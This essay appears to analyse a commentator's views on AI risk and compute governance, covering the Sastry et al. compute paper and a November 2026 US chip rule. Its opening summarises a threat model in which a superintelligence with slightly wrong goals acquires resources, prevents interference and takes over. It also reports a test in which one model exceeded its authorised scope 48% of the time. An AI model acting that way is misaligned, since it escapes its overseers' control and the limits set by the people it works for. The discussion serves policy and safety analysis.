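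Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody writes its goals into it. The goals it ends up with may match the intended ones only in situations that came up in training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would still have reason to acquire resources and prevent interference, and it could win any conflict with humanity. Its makers would also get only one try, because testing weaker systems can't show how a system will behave once it is strong enough to take over, and by then nobody could correct it.

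I think the best objection is to that last step. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can find and fix faults in each generation, then use systems they understand fairly well to check the next ones. Nothing inspected or retrained humans partway through their evolution. Some evidence supports this objection. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

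Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that OpenAI designed this test after a known incident and that neither model was close to being able to take over, so the test is weak evidence about the case they fear. The objection also depends on people having enough time between generations to notice what went wrong. They will have less time if AI keeps speeding up AI research, as it seems to have done at Anthropic.

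## What AI companies and governments should do

Dr Waku's clearest statement on whether governments can slow or steer AI is about chips. On 25 November 2024, Dr Waku recommended a detailed paper on why "it makes sense to concentrate on restricting compute" rather than, for example, talent. "Makes sense" is Dr Waku's own judgment, so Dr Waku was endorsing the general approach, though not necessarily every policy in the paper.

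Training an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these to govern. The paper's nineteen authors included five people then at OpenAI, along with academics and policy researchers.

### Why chips are easier to control

Data and algorithms are information, and once somebody publishes them, anyone can copy them almost for free. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. But a chip is a physical object that whoever holds it can unplug, and the processing power one developer is using is unavailable to everyone else.

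Chips are also hard to hide in the quantities needed to train a leading model. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip when the paper came out, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Inspectors can count the chips inside a data centre and look up how fast they run. Very few companies make these chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. A government that can influence any of these companies can influence almost everyone who wants to train a leading model.

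However, finding a data centre doesn't reveal what is running in it. Learning that requires monitoring the computations or making the owner report them.

Talent is a much less promising target. It's hard to measure how good a researcher is, and citation counts are a poor guide. Limits on what people may work on, or with whom, quickly conflict with privacy and freedom of thought and association. Governments influence talent through visas and research funding, but few people would want them to go much further. Researchers can also withhold their own work. When Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US military contract, the company withdrew from it.

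Dr Waku's summary of the paper is fair but narrow. Sastry and colleagues spend more time comparing compute with data and algorithms than with talent, and restriction is only one of the options they discuss. Governments could also require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or keep an international register of chips. They could give extra compute to beneficial projects, or make risky training runs depend on the consent of several parties. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable, and Dr Waku's post doesn't single any out.

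The paper's argument for acting before a model exists is probably its most important part for anyone worried about existential risk. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Anyone who steals the model, or downloads it after its developer releases it, can run it almost anywhere. Regulators who wait until people are using a dangerous model may therefore have no practical way left to control it.

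### Where the argument is weaker

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. At the rate Dr Waku gave in March 2025, a developer four years from now could match today's models with a sixty-fourth of the compute. A legal compute threshold that covers models with a dangerous ability now could miss such models completely by then. Chips also get cheaper, and developers may learn to spread one training run over several smaller sites, which would be harder to spot.

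Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute as long as scaling keeps improving performance, so a small number of rich developers will reach each new ability first. This argument applies better to some of Dr Waku's categories of risk than to others. An AI able to escape human control would presumably appear first at one of those few developers, where regulators could be watching. The risk of misuse depends more on a model's absolute level of ability. Once a model good enough to help design a virus becomes cheap to train, the danger is much the same whether or not better models exist.

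Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. Researchers stripped them from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were public. They spent $200 and used a single chip, so no plausible limit on data centres would have stopped them.

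The controls themselves are also risky. Reports from cloud companies could expose customers' private activities or trade secrets, and a remote off switch for chips would attract hackers. Above all, a government that can deny compute to reckless companies could also use that power against critics and political opponents. Sastry and colleagues, who call compute governance "a double-edged sword", want it to exclude consumer hardware and other small-scale computing, to protect privacy by design, and to apply only where waiting for harm would be too late. They also want regular reviews and legal safeguards. Dr Waku's one-sentence recommendation doesn't include these conditions, but the case for restricting compute is much weaker without them.

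### The US chip rule of November 2026

The US has been tightening its controls on selling advanced chips to China since October 2022. By early 2024, Sastry and colleagues had described three ways around them: smuggling, using chips that the controls didn't cover, and renting computing power from data centres abroad. A new US rule targeted the third on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

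According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or have their ultimate parent there. The same applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of combined chip speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than 4% of the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as an example.

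The limit covers linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one customer's work among several connected buildings. It also applies when an existing data centre changes what it uses its chips for. The rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but it exempts many US-owned buyers.

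The rule relies on several properties that Sastry and colleagues described. Officials can set a limit because they can add up the speed of the chips, and they can enforce it abroad because the chips depend on American technology. The rule also formally scrapped a Biden-era classification for exports of model weights, after BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it. Whatever the reason for the change, US policy is now closer to Dr Waku's advice to concentrate on compute.

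But this control came four years after the first ones, which suggests that withholding chips is harder in practice than unplugging a machine. The licence requirement also depends on what the seller knows, so a Chinese company that hides its ownership well enough might still be able to rent what it wants.

### Early effects on Chinese companies

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months. If those forecasts are about right, the US can significantly slow Chinese AI developers by controlling chips,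 but it can't stop them this way.

They are still forecasts. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to flagship models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 partly to the rule, but it was published one week after the rule took effect. Companies may have changed their plans in advance, but a week is very little time for a chip rule to delay a model.

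The other cause it named was a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making their models harder for Chinese developers to distill. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise described simultaneous pressure from the US government and American AI companies. Nobody can yet tell how much of the slowdown is due to the rule.

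Distillation is also a problem for the advice to concentrate on compute. A company that can learn from a rival's finished model gets some of the benefit of the rival's chips without owning them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned two days before the rule took effect that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. Restrictions on compute may therefore work only alongside restrictions on access to the best models, and the companies that sell those models largely control that access.

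Even if the rule clearly slowed Chinese developers, that wouldn't show it had made AI safer. Dr Waku recommended restricting compute "for AI safety", whereas the rule is about national security. Its main test distinguishes between companies by where they have their headquarters, regardless of how careful they are. A longer lead could let American companies slow down without being overtaken, but they could also use it to go faster.

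### China as a partner

Sastry and colleagues also warn about the long term, since cutting China off from American chips gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Building one would be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, the US would lose much of its ability to influence Chinese AI through compute, and the two countries would depend on each other less.

In a post on 21 March 2025, Dr Waku wrote that a "technological separation" was growing between the two sides, alongside the ideological one. Dr Waku described hearing an institution tell people not to bring devices with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek installed to a fairly important meeting, obviously for fear that data would end up in China. The post reads more like an observation than a complaint, and it doesn't connect the separation to restrictions on compute.

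Dr Waku also seems to think that Chinese work on AI safety deserves attention. On 17 November 2024, eight days before recommending the compute paper, Dr Waku called Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* "a great resource". The later $100 gift to the AI Governance Exchange came with the comment "a worthy project". This is compatible with support for restricting compute, since a government can limit chip sales and still talk to Chinese researchers about safety. But Chinese officials may be less willing to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold their companies back. Dr Waku doesn't say in the posts whether restricting compute or cooperating on safety should take priority.

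### Safety institutes, laws and OpenAI

On 5 June 2025, Dr Waku reported that the US AI Safety Institute was becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dr Waku thought the new mandate sounded "pretty similar" and joked that Canada had the name first, since the Canadian AI Safety Institute has the same initials. This relaxed response to the US dropping "safety" from the name may well have been right, since what such an institute tests matters more than what it's called. But the staff's priorities can change even if the mandate sounds the same, so the post is a first impression rather than a verdict on US policy.

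Dr Waku's Bluesky posts from November 2024 to June 2025 don't appear to take a position on a pause in AI development, the EU AI Act or an international treaty. They also don't appear to discuss SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, but the governor had already vetoed it in September 2024. The published description of Dr Waku's interview with The ControlAI Podcast covers security and mentions no policies, and giving the interview doesn't show that Dr Waku agrees with the host.

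No statement by Dr Waku has been found on the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in May 2024, or later exits from the company. Altman's dismissal and the May 2024 departures predate the Bluesky posts, so any commentary from the time is most likely in the videos.
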